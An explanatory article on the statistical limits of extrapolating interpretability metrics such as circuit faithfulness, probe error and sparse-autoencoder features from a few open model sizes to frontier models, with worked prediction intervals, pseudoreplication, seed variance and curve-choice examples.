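# Statistical limits of extrapolating interpretability metrics from a handful of model sizes

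## What is measured inside models, and why only a few sizes are available

Extrapolating an interpretability metric means measuring some property inside several small or mid-sized language models, fitting a trend against model size, and using the trend to predict the property's value in a much larger model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the weights adjusted during training. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They do most of this work on models that anyone can download, and many hope the results will carry over to frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, whose developers usually keep the weights private. A trend across sizes links the downloadable models to the frontier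 models, and it is typically fitted to four to eight data points.

### Model families and their size series

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, with a shared design and broadly the same training recipe. The members that differ mainly in parameter count form the family's size series.

Pythia is the cleanest example because its makers built it for research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million (70M) to 12 billion (12B) parameters, on the same public text in the same order. They did this twice, once with the full text collection and once with near-duplicates removed, and released 154 checkpoints (states saved during training) for every model. They had found no existing suite that combined public data, a documented training order and a consistent design across sizes spanning several factors of ten.

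Most other series are product lines, with sizes chosen to fit on a phone, a laptop or a server rather than to suit curve fitting. In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes because they suit users with limited hardware. The team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six further sizes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four sizes, and its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 series, which has three. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code along with the weights, presented three sizes in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) added two.

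The table lists the dense models of each series, meaning those that use all their parameters on every token.

| Series | Dense sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | One trillion ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 171 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 51 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 144 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.6 | 31 |
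| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 27 | 37 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 53 | 31 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 4.6 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 31B | 13 | 32 |

Llama 3.1 comes closest to a trillion parameters, but it has only three sizes, with none between 70B and 405B. Qwen2.5 has the most sizes of the recent series.

Model size, the horizontal axis of such a plot, can be counted in different ways. Biderman and colleagues name their Pythia models by total parameters but recommend counting only the parameters outside the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. On that count the smallest Pythia model has 18.9M parameters instead of 70M, and the largest is about 600 times its size instead of 171 times. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models. They account for 302M parameters in the 1B Gemma 3 model, close to a third, and about 5% of the 27B one. The smallest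 Gemma 4 model has 2.3B effective parameters but stores 5B in total.

### Circuits, probes and features

Researchers who look for a circuit treat the model as a graph. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), the nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a small subset of nodes and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

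One of their tasks starts from the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model continues with *Mary*, and the difference between the logits (raw scores) of *Mary* and *John* measures how strongly it predicts *Mary* over *John*. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on this sentence but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted version, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is *John*. If the model still answers *Mary*, the circuit is enough to produce that answer. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains. If the difference is 4.0 for the whole model and 3.2 for the circuit alone, the circuit is 80% faithful.

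In each model, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% faithfulness. They used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would hurt task performance, kept the connections with the highest scores, and searched over circuits ranging from one connection to 5% of all connections. A trend study can track faithfulness at a fixed circuit size or, as theirs does, circuit size at a fixed faithfulness. They measured size by the number of nodes.

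Researchers use linear probes for the simpler test of whether a weighted sum of activations is enough to identify a property of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) use pairs of statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and the same statement with the Marine Corps in place of the Army (false). For the simpler of their two kinds of probe, they record the activations of one layer at the last token (3,584 numbers in a 7B Qwen2.5 model) and fit a weight to each so that the sum separates false statements from true ones.

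The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three false statements (the positives here) get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Wu and Wei plot the probe error, 1 minus AUROC, which in this example is 0.22. A low error shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, which Tigges and colleagues give as a reason for preferring circuits.

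A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer list of numbers,

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc),

in which the function f leaves nearly every entry at zero. It then rebuilds the original vector as W_dec·z + b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that the rebuilt vector comes close to h while few entries of z are active. The entries form a dictionary, and each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. When an entry fires on one recognisable concept, researchers call that direction a feature. They go to this trouble because the model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once.

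The number of features found in a model depends on what the researcher counts. In a dictionary of 16,000 entries, for example, perhaps 12,000 fire at least once on a sample of text, and human readers can name a concept for perhaps 9,000. A researcher could plot either number as "features found". The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, which caps both counts.

A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders to look for planning in Qwen3 models. When the 14B model is given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", features for *accountant* are active before it outputs *an*. Hanna and Ameisen traced how such features influence one another and the output, which gives a circuit with features as its nodes.

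### Why outsiders cannot simply measure the large models

The plainest obstacle is access. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare anonymous answers side by side, the highest-placed open model in June 2026 stood fifteenth. The Gemma team reproduces part of that ranking in its *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, with parameter counts, and has to leave the entry for the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, blank. An outsider who forecasts a metric for such a model lacks the weights and also the number to put on the horizontal axis. Families that look open can close at the top, too. The Qwen team released the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 but offered two mixture-of-experts models of the same generation only as a hosted service. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a small part of its parameters.)

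Some very large models are open, including Kimi K2.6 with one trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion, both mixture-of-experts models on the same leaderboard. Anyone may download them, but at the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2,000 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the largest Gemma 4. They are also released one or two at a time, without the smaller versions needed to form a series.

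Outsiders who wanted to train the missing sizes themselves would have to pay for a separate pretraining run (the main stage of training, on raw text) for each one. Ettinger and colleagues put the work on their 32B Olmo model at about 56 days on 1,024 H100s (Nvidia's data-centre processors), or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, with little allowance for testing new ideas along the way. Meta spent 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on pretraining its 405B model. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, reproduces Meta's figure and gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for the Olmo model, so Meta's run took about 36 times as many operations. At the Olmo team's price per operation, a 405B model would cost roughly $70 million to pretrain.

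Interpretability tools also limit which sizes can be measured, and they often cover fewer sizes than the models do. A transcoder replaces one MLP, so the 14B Qwen3 model needs 40, one per layer, and the 32B model would need 64. Hanna and Ameisen used a set that covers 0.6B to 14B, and they tested the 32B model on behaviour only. Tigges and colleagues ran their circuit search on six of the eight Pythia sizes, leaving out 6.9B and 12B because of the compute required. Probes need much less compute, and Wu and Wei could run theirs on all seven Qwen2.5 models. They also studied 13 models from four other families, with at most four from any one family.

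### From a few measurements to a forecast

Suppose a probe has an error of 0.20 on a 1B model and 0.10 on a 10B model of the same family, and that two or three models of sizes in between fall on the same line. Getting from these numbers to a statement about a frontier model takes four steps.

1. Measure. Researchers apply one procedure to each model in the series and get one number per model. The number depends on choices such as the 80% bar for a circuit, the layer that a probe reads or the length of a dictionary, and it shifts with the random seed and the example sentences. For the task with John and Mary, Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences.

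2. Fit. They pick a curve and estimate its constants. A frequent pick is the power law y = A·N^(−α), where N is the model size; it becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In the example, with N in billions, A is 0.20 and α is 0.30, which halves the error with every factor of ten. A handful of noisy points leaves α uncertain, and other curves may pass just as close to the same points and then part ways beyond them.

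3. Extend. They insert the size of the target. At one trillion parameters the power law gives an error of 0.025. This assumes that the pattern persists where nobody has measured, and that size produced it in the first place. Members of a family can also differ in the amount of training text, in architecture, or in whether the smaller ones learned from the outputs of a larger one.

4. Conclude. They turn the number into a claim, for example that a probe will be a good enough safety monitor for the next frontier model. That model may belong to another family, with a different training history and an undisclosed size. The metric may also be the wrong one for the claim: an AUROC of 0.975 does not reveal how many false alarms a monitor raises when one request in ten thousand is harmful. And since the smallest models have to manage the task before anyone can measure it across the series, the tasks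 lean towards easy ones.

The third step has to extrapolate further for some metrics than for others. One trillion parameters is 83 times the size of the largest Pythia model and 71 times the size of the 14B Qwen3 model, the largest with transcoders, or about 1.9 orders of magnitude in either case. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap would be 2.1 orders. The Qwen3 models with transcoders span only 1.4 orders of magnitude, less than the gap to one trillion parameters. The Pythia models with circuits span 1.6 orders, from 70M to 2.8B, and the gap to one trillion is 2.6. Probes on Qwen2.5 need the least extrapolation of the three, with a span of 2.2 orders and a gap of 1.1.

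These distances count total parameters. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32B of its trillion parameters on any one token, about as many as the dense 31B Gemma 4 model, so there is almost no gap to extrapolate across if we count active parameters instead. It is not obvious whether the size of a circuit or the error of a probe should depend on total or active parameters.

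## How far a straight line through four to eight points can be trusted

The uncertainty of a forecast depends on the gap between the largest measured model and the target, the number of models measured, the spread of their sizes, and the scatter of the measurements. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a trend line, combines all four in one formula that a reader can check by hand.

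### Fitting the line and finding its error

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size in billions of parameters, so that 1B is 0, 10B is 1 and one trillion (1T) is 3. Let y be the metric. The method assumes that each measurement is a point on a straight line plus an error,

yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ,

and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ at every size. Least squares picks the a and b that minimise the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Setting the derivative of that sum with respect to a to zero gives a = ȳ − b·x̄, where the bars denote averages over the n models. The line therefore passes through the average point. The same step for b gives the slope, the change in the metric per factor of ten in size:

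b = Sxy / Sxx, with Sxy = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) and Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Sxx grows with the spread of the sizes, which is why a long series pins down a slope better than a short one.

The distance from a measurement to the line is its residual, and the residual scatter

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2))

estimates σ. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to choose two constants. A line through two points leaves no residuals at all, however noisy the points are.

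The slope is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or σ²/Sxx, so its standard error is s/√Sxx.

For a new model of size x₀ the forecast is ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄). Its variance has a part for the new model's own deviation from the line (σ²), a part for the error in the average height ȳ (σ²/n) and a part for the error in the slope, which grows with the distance from the average size (σ²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx). Nobody knows σ, so s has to stand in for it, and the price is a larger multiplier. Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom supplies this multiplier in place of the familiar 1.96. The 95% prediction interval is then the forecast plus or minus

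t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Dropping the 1 under the root gives a narrower band, which covers only the average of many hypothetical models of size x₀. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) draws this kind of band for language-model loss, and it widens with the logarithmic distance from the fitted runs. A forecast for one particular frontier model needs the 1, because that model will itself deviate from the average for its size.

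### An invented series of five models

Here is an invented series in which faithfulness rises with size. The sizes lie half an order of magnitude apart.

| Size | x | Faithfulness | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.702 | −0.002 |
| 3.2B | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.733 | +0.007 |
| 10B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.764 | −0.014 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.795 | +0.015 |
| 100B | 2 | 0.82 | 0.826 | −0.006 |

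The means are x̄ = 1 and ȳ = 0.764. Sxx is 2.5 and Sxy is 0.155, so the slope is 0.062 per factor of ten. The squared residuals add up to 0.00051, so the residual standard deviation is s = √(0.00051/3) = 0.013, and the standard error of the slope is 0.0082. With three degrees of freedom, the critical value of t is 3.18, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.036 to 0.088. The line accounts for 95% of the variation in faithfulness (R² = 0.95), and most readers would call this a clean trend.

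At 1T the forecast is 0.888 and the half-width is 3.18 × 0.013 × √(1 + 0.2 + 4/2.5) = 0.069, so the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.96. Its lower end equals the value measured at 100B, so the data are compatible with no gain from a tenfold increase. At 10T the forecast is 0.950 and the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.04, although a share cannot exceed 1. The formula does not impose that limit, and a curve that levels off might fit the same five points about as well.

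The 1T forecast is also a weighted sum of the five measurements, with weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 from the smallest model to the largest. If the 100B model had measured 0.05 lower, the forecast would drop by 0.05. At 10T the 100B model's weight is 1.4, so the same change would lower the forecast by 0.07. The extrapolation depends most on the largest model, which is usually the most expensive to measure again.

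### Half-widths for four to eight models

The half-width is s times a factor that depends only on the model sizes. The table gives this factor for n sizes evenly spaced across two orders of magnitude, such as 1B to 100B.

| n | t | Root, one order beyond | Half-width, one order beyond | Root, two orders beyond | Half-width, two orders beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.30 | 1.75 | 7.5 s | 2.30 | 9.9 s |
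| 5 | 3.18 | 1.67 | 5.3 s | 2.19 | 7.0 s |
| 6 | 2.78 | 1.61 | 4.5 s | 2.09 | 5.8 s |
| 7 | 2.57 | 1.56 | 4.0 s | 2.01 | 5.2 s |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1.51 | 3.7 s | 1.94 | 4.7 s |

Going from four models to eight halves the width of the prediction interval one order of magnitude beyond the measured range. Most of that gain comes from the t multiplier, which shrinks by a factor of 1.76, while the square-root term shrinks by only 1.15. If σ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and four models would give a half-width of 3.4σ. Even in the middle of the measured range, a four-point fit predicts a fifth model's value only to within ±4.8s.

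The multiplier has to be that large because four points give a poor estimate of σ. With two degrees of freedom, s is at most half of σ in 22% of cases, because the points happen to fall close to the line. With eight points, this happens in 4% of cases. A researcher who sees four points close to a line therefore cannot tell whether the metric has little noise or the points fell there by chance.

Model sizes in real series are unevenly spaced. The next table applies the formula to series from the first section, extrapolating to one trillion total parameters.

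| Series | Models measured | t | Root | Half-width at 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all sizes | 3 | 12.7 | 1.53 | 19.5 s |
| Qwen3, sizes with transcoders | 5 | 3.18 | 2.52 | 8.0 s |
| Pythia, sizes with circuits | 6 | 2.78 | 2.66 | 7.4 s |
| Qwen2.5, sizes with probes | 7 | 2.57 | 1.59 | 4.1 s |

The largest Llama 3.1 model is within a factor of 2.5 of the target size, but Llama 3.1 still has by far the worst multiple of s, because fitting a line to three points leaves one degree of freedom. Since s differs between metrics, the table compares the designs but doesn't show which metric is easier to forecast.

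For a power law, the same formulas apply to the logarithm of y, and the half-width becomes a factor that multiplies and divides the forecast. The probe's error falls from 0.20 at 1B to 0.10 at 10B across five models evenly spaced in log size, with a scatter of 0.03 in base-10 logarithms, or about 7%. At 1T the half-width is 10.6 × 0.03 = 0.32, a factor of 2.1, so the predicted probe error of 0.025 has an interval from 0.012 to 0.052. The multiplier of 10.6 is so large because the five models span only one order of magnitude and 1T is two orders beyond the largest.

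### Why a high R² is weak evidence about a forecast

R² is calculated only from the measured models, so it is 0.95 for the invented series whether the target is 1T or 10T, even though the interval at 10T is a third wider. It also has no equivalent of the t multiplier, which widens the interval when n is small. Suppose two series, one with four models and one with eight, both have R² = 0.95 and a slope of b per order of magnitude, with sizes evenly spaced over two orders. One order beyond the largest measured model, the interval's half-width is 1.8b with four models and 0.64b with eight. The line rises by only b over that order. With four models, the interval therefore extends well below the line's height at the largest measured model, so the fit cannot establish that the metric keeps rising.

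A straight line fitted to four models can have a high R² by chance alone. For a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation coefficient r. If the metric has no trend and the errors are normal, r from four models is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. One trendless series in ten therefore has an r of at least 0.9 in absolute value, which gives an R² of 0.81 or more.

Collecting more data does not correct a wrong model of the noise. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, examined power laws that relate a city's output to its population. Researchers fit these the same way, using least squares on logarithms and reporting R² and a confidence interval for the exponent. They point out that an R² near 1 does not make the data a likely outcome of the model, and that the interval is valid only if the model holds, which it typically did not in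 their 15 datasets. For the economic output of Brazil's 5,565 municipalities, the usual fit gave an exponent of 1.04, while a model with normal errors and a variance proportional to the mean gave 2.00. Six language models are far too few to test such assumptions, so a confidence interval fitted to them depends on assumptions that have not been checked.

Some studies, including work on circuit size, report a correlation with model size instead of a slope. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for it. Convert r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and convert the two ends back:

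tanh(z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

For r = 0.9 and four models, the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.998, so it includes a fairly strong trend in the opposite direction. It narrows to 0.33 to 0.99 with six models and 0.53 to 0.98 with eight. The invented series has r = 0.974, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.998. The formula breaks down at n = 3 because the standard error becomes infinite. Knowing r precisely would still not be enough to make a forecast, because r has no units and a shallow trend can have the same r as a steep one.

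### Why more prompts, checkpoints or layers do not add model sizes

A study that measures six models on 1,000 prompts in 30 layers produces 180,000 numbers, but it has only six data points for a trend across model sizes. Statisticians call the mistake of counting all the numbers pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes it as confusing data points with independent samples and gives the example of ten rats that each take a coordination test on three consecutive days. The experiment yields thirty scores, but if each rat receives a treatment once, the sample size for testing the treatment's effect is ten.

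*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest entity that yields a measurement. In a series of model sizes, the treatment is the parameter count and the experimental unit is a pretraining run. Prompts, layers and checkpoints are observational units within that run, and they share its weights and the chance effects of its training.

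Suppose a researcher measures each model in the invented series at ten layers, all ten layers of a model give the same value, and the software wrongly treats the results as 50 independent points. The slope stays at 0.062, but its standard error falls from 0.0082 to 0.0021. The interval at 1T shrinks from ±0.069 to ±0.023, even though the researcher has learned nothing new about how faithfulness varies with size.

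*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) averages within groups of related prompts before computing any statistics, and estimates that treating individual rows as independent would inflate one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) shows that treating 64 overlapping subsamples from the same model as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05.

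Comparing pairs of runs also makes a sample look larger than it is. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning moves a model's internal features further than a rerun of the same fine-tuning would. Four runs give six pairs. But they proved that, if the unmodified model behaves like one more run under the null hypothesis, k runs cannot certify a p-value below 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for four runs, however large the effect or the number of pairs.

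Using more prompts reduces the noise in measuring each model, but not the variation between training runs. Both contribute to the scatter around the line. Measurement noise has variance σ_prompt²/m for m independent prompts, and variation between runs has variance σ_run². In a fine-tuning study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error from 1,000 test items. If that ratio held for a size series, unlimited prompts would reduce the standard deviation of the scatter by only 11%.

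### What repeated pretraining runs show

A random seed fixes a model's starting weights and often the order of its training text. Developers normally release one run per size, so the residuals of a size trend combine seed variation with measurement noise and any real curvature, and nobody can separate them. The interval accounts for seed noise if that noise is normally distributed and equally large at every size. Repeated pretraining runs give reasons to doubt both conditions.

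*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public set of repeated training runs, adds nine new runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, for ten runs per size. Benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent within a size, but two of the ten 410M runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for that size and had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher with a single 410M run would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these outliers at the largest size, where an outlier distorts a forecast most. Runs with equal accuracy also gave different answers. Two runs of the same size agreed on individual multiple-choice answers at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

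van der Wal and colleagues also trained linear probes for seven linguistic properties at checkpoints throughout training. Between sizes, the trajectories of the probe scores had an average correlation of 0.99, from which they conclude that small models are strongly indicative of larger ones. That correlation runs over checkpoints and tasks, so it probably owes much to the rise that every model shows as training gets going. The final probe score could climb with size, level off or dip, and the trajectories would still correlate strongly.

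*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) comes closest to a size trend with proper replication. Trott measured attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their layer varied, with some 14M runs forming them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. In a regression on log size, the peak strength of this attention rose with a slope of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.01. Because the seeds are true replicates, that small error is valid for the range he covered. But the 36 models come in only four sizes, spread over 1.5 orders of magnitude, and a trillion parameters is 3.4 orders of magnitude beyond the largest.

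Seed noise also seems to change with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differed among five runs per size. Runs of the larger models drew closer together again late in training, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Scatter estimated mostly from small models would therefore be too high for large ones. The 410M outliers suggest instead that larger models may go wrong more often, although two bad runs are too few to establish a rate.

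Above 410M there is less evidence about variation between runs, and most of it concerns benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3B model, even when only the starting weights changed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the measured effect of a training method on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds of a 3B model, while the baseline varied by 1.6 points. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one of three 1.3B runs diverged, and describes independent seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons at this scale. Cost is the usual reason they are uncommon. *ReScraper* (2026) measured seed variance only at 400M, and found a standard deviation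 of 0.0039 around an average benchmark score of 0.154.

Training every size on the same text in the same order, as in Pythia, removes little of this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the sources of randomness in a 300M model, with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, and nearly as large when only one did (0.0076 for starting weights, 0.0072 for data order).

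Seed noise depends on the metric, so a researcher cannot use the noise in one metric to estimate the noise in another. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared how similar each layer's activations are to every other layer's, and the pattern hardly changed over three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. The graph of co-active features that Chen and colleagues built for a 1.7B Qwen3 model was much less stable. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed produced graphs 0.034 to 0.038 apart, on a scale from 0 for identical graphs to 1 for graphs with no shared edges. Fine-tuning had moved the model's graph only 0.057 to 0.062 from its starting point. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU, without any retraining, shifted it by about as much as changing the seed did.

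A trend that rests on one run per size can disappear when the runs are repeated. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7B model fine-tuned once at each of four training-set sizes, with an apparent effect of size. The effect vanished when the model was retrained with three new seeds per size. Going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples produced a positive change for one seed and a negative change for the other two. An effect over such a short range would be hard to detect anyway, but the original table showed no sign of the problem.

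If a straight line is the right model, extra seeds would narrow the interval considerably. With three runs instead of one at each of five sizes, the half-width one order of magnitude beyond the range drops from 5.3s to 2.7s. Repeated runs would also make it possible to test the line, which is wrong if the averages at each size stray from it by more than the seeds at that size stray from one another. But averaging over seeds does not remove a quirk shared by all runs of one size, such as an unusual number of attention heads, and only adding more sizes would reduce its influence.

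### What the prediction interval does not cover

If we repeatedly drew new errors, fitted the line and forecast one more model from the same process, the 95% interval would contain that model's value 95% of the time. Each of these conditions can fail for a frontier model.

The true trend may bend outside the measured range. Zhao and Ren state that their band is conditional on the power law and on an assumed floor for the loss, and they recommend testing the fit on held-out sizes. The new model may also come from a different process. Trott asks which population a sample of models represents and notes that commercial and research interests determine which models exist. Seven Qwen2.5 models show what one team's recipe produced in 2024, and the formula doesn't account for another company's data, architecture or post-training.

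Guessing a closed model's undisclosed size adds an error in addition to the ±0.069. If the guess is off by a factor of three, the forecast from the invented series moves by 0.03, or by 0.04 if the slope is at its upper limit of 0.088.

Choosing which trend to report adds an error that readers can't estimate from the published fit. If a researcher tries several layers, tasks and thresholds and reports the trend that fits best, its residuals are small partly by luck, so s is too small. In the HALDETECT exercise, the best adapter came from one of sixteen runs and was trained on 2,600 examples, but fresh runs with those examples did worse on average than fresh runs with 2,000.

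## How the choice of curve and scale changes the forecast

A prediction interval assumes that the trend is a straight line on the axes the researcher chose, which five points can't confirm. In the invented series, faithfulness rises from 0.70 at 1B to 0.82 at 100B, and at least three ordinary curves pass close to all five values but diverge above 100B.

### Three curves through the same five points

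A straight line predicts the same gain in faithfulness for every factor of ten in size, without limit. A power law in the remaining error, 1 − faithfulness = A·N^(−α), where N is model size in billions of parameters, predicts that every factor of ten removes the same fraction of the error, so faithfulness approaches 1. Faithfulness may also have a ceiling below 1, perhaps because the method of finding circuits misses some part of the behaviour at any size. With a ceiling of 0.90, the curve is 0.90 − faithfulness = B·N^(−β). Each curve has two constants to fit. Least squares on the logarithms gives A = 0.30 and α = 0.12 for the first power law, and B = 0.21 and β = 0.21 for the second.

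| Curve | Sum of squared residuals | Value at 100B | Forecast at 1T | Forecast at 10T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.00051 | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.950 |
| Power law in the remaining error | 0.00053 | 0.823 | 0.864 | 0.896 |
| Levelling off at 0.90 | 0.00066 | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.870 |

Inside the measured range, no two of these curves differ by more than 0.01, which is less than the scatter of a single measurement (0.013). At 10T they differ by up to 0.08, and the circuit fails to reproduce 5% of the behaviour on one curve and 13% on another. The straight line has the smallest residuals, but assuming normal errors with the same scatter as the measurements, the data favour it over the levelling-off curve by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. If the levelling-off curve were correct, reaching typical odds of 20 to 1 against the line would take about five independent training runs at every size.

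Estimating the ceiling from the data doesn't help. The best-fitting ceiling is about 1.4, which is impossible for a share, and the resulting curve's residuals are barely smaller than the line's. Every ceiling from 0.90 upwards fits nearly as well.

Some researchers choose a line because it seems cautious. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) covers four model sizes and uses a linear regression instead of a logarithmic or exponential one to avoid overfitting. A line is a sensible way to describe four points, but it is a strong assumption for extrapolation because it rules out diminishing returns. It also has no fewer free parameters than a curve with a fixed ceiling.

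A floor on an error distorts a forecast in the same way as a ceiling on a score. The invented probe's error halves from 0.20 at 1B to 0.10 at 10B, and the power law gave an interval of 0.012 to 0.052 at 1T. A curve with a floor of 0.05 matches the same two values and stays within 4% of the power law at every size between them, well inside the assumed scatter of 7%. At 1T, it gives 0.056, which is outside the interval.

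### What happens with a hundred runs instead of five

It would be natural to blame all this on having so few points. The fitting of language-model loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, suggests otherwise. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the study known as Chinchilla, which describes loss as

L = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is a floor that neither can lower. There are five constants to estimate and no formula that delivers them directly.

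Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers choose a grid of starting values for the constants. From each starting point, an optimiser adjusts the constants in small steps until the misfit stops falling, and the researchers keep the best result. They measure the misfit on the logarithm of the loss with a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of errors below about 0.1% and in proportion to larger ones, so the misfit is roughly an average percentage error. The misfit has many local minima, so the optimiser may stop at a poor one. The procedure also returns only one set of constants, with no indication of whether very different ones would fit as well.

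The Chinchilla study itself shows how this step can go wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed its data from the published figures. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, they found that the reported constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly and that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The intervals came from bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many resampled versions of the data and taking the spread of the results. The optimiser stopped too early in those refits, so the spread was too small. A later reanalysis found that some of the study's conclusions, such as the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, still hold up fairly well.

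Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much the predictions of two curves can differ at larger scales if both fit the measured runs equally well. They used four published sets of training runs: 123 runs from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from a set by Apple researchers, and 81 from an open project called Delphi. For each set, they ran the usual fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other constants that gave the same misfit or a lower one. They kept the two curves that predicted the highest and the lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute in the set. The two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss differ by a factor of 14 in the set with the best agreement and 146 in the set with the worst.

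The comparison uses a fixed 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model trained with 300 times the compute therefore has about 17 times the parameters, which is close to the increase from the 72B Qwen2.5 model to a one-trillion-parameter model. Forecasts that differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in compute differ by a factor of about 4 to 12 in the model size needed.

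The optimiser causes part of this spread. The usual procedure's misfit was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than a grid of 3,125. A better optimiser would leave fewer curves that fit equally well. But the search for the two extreme curves was also local, so the true spread at the recorded misfit is at least as wide as the one found.

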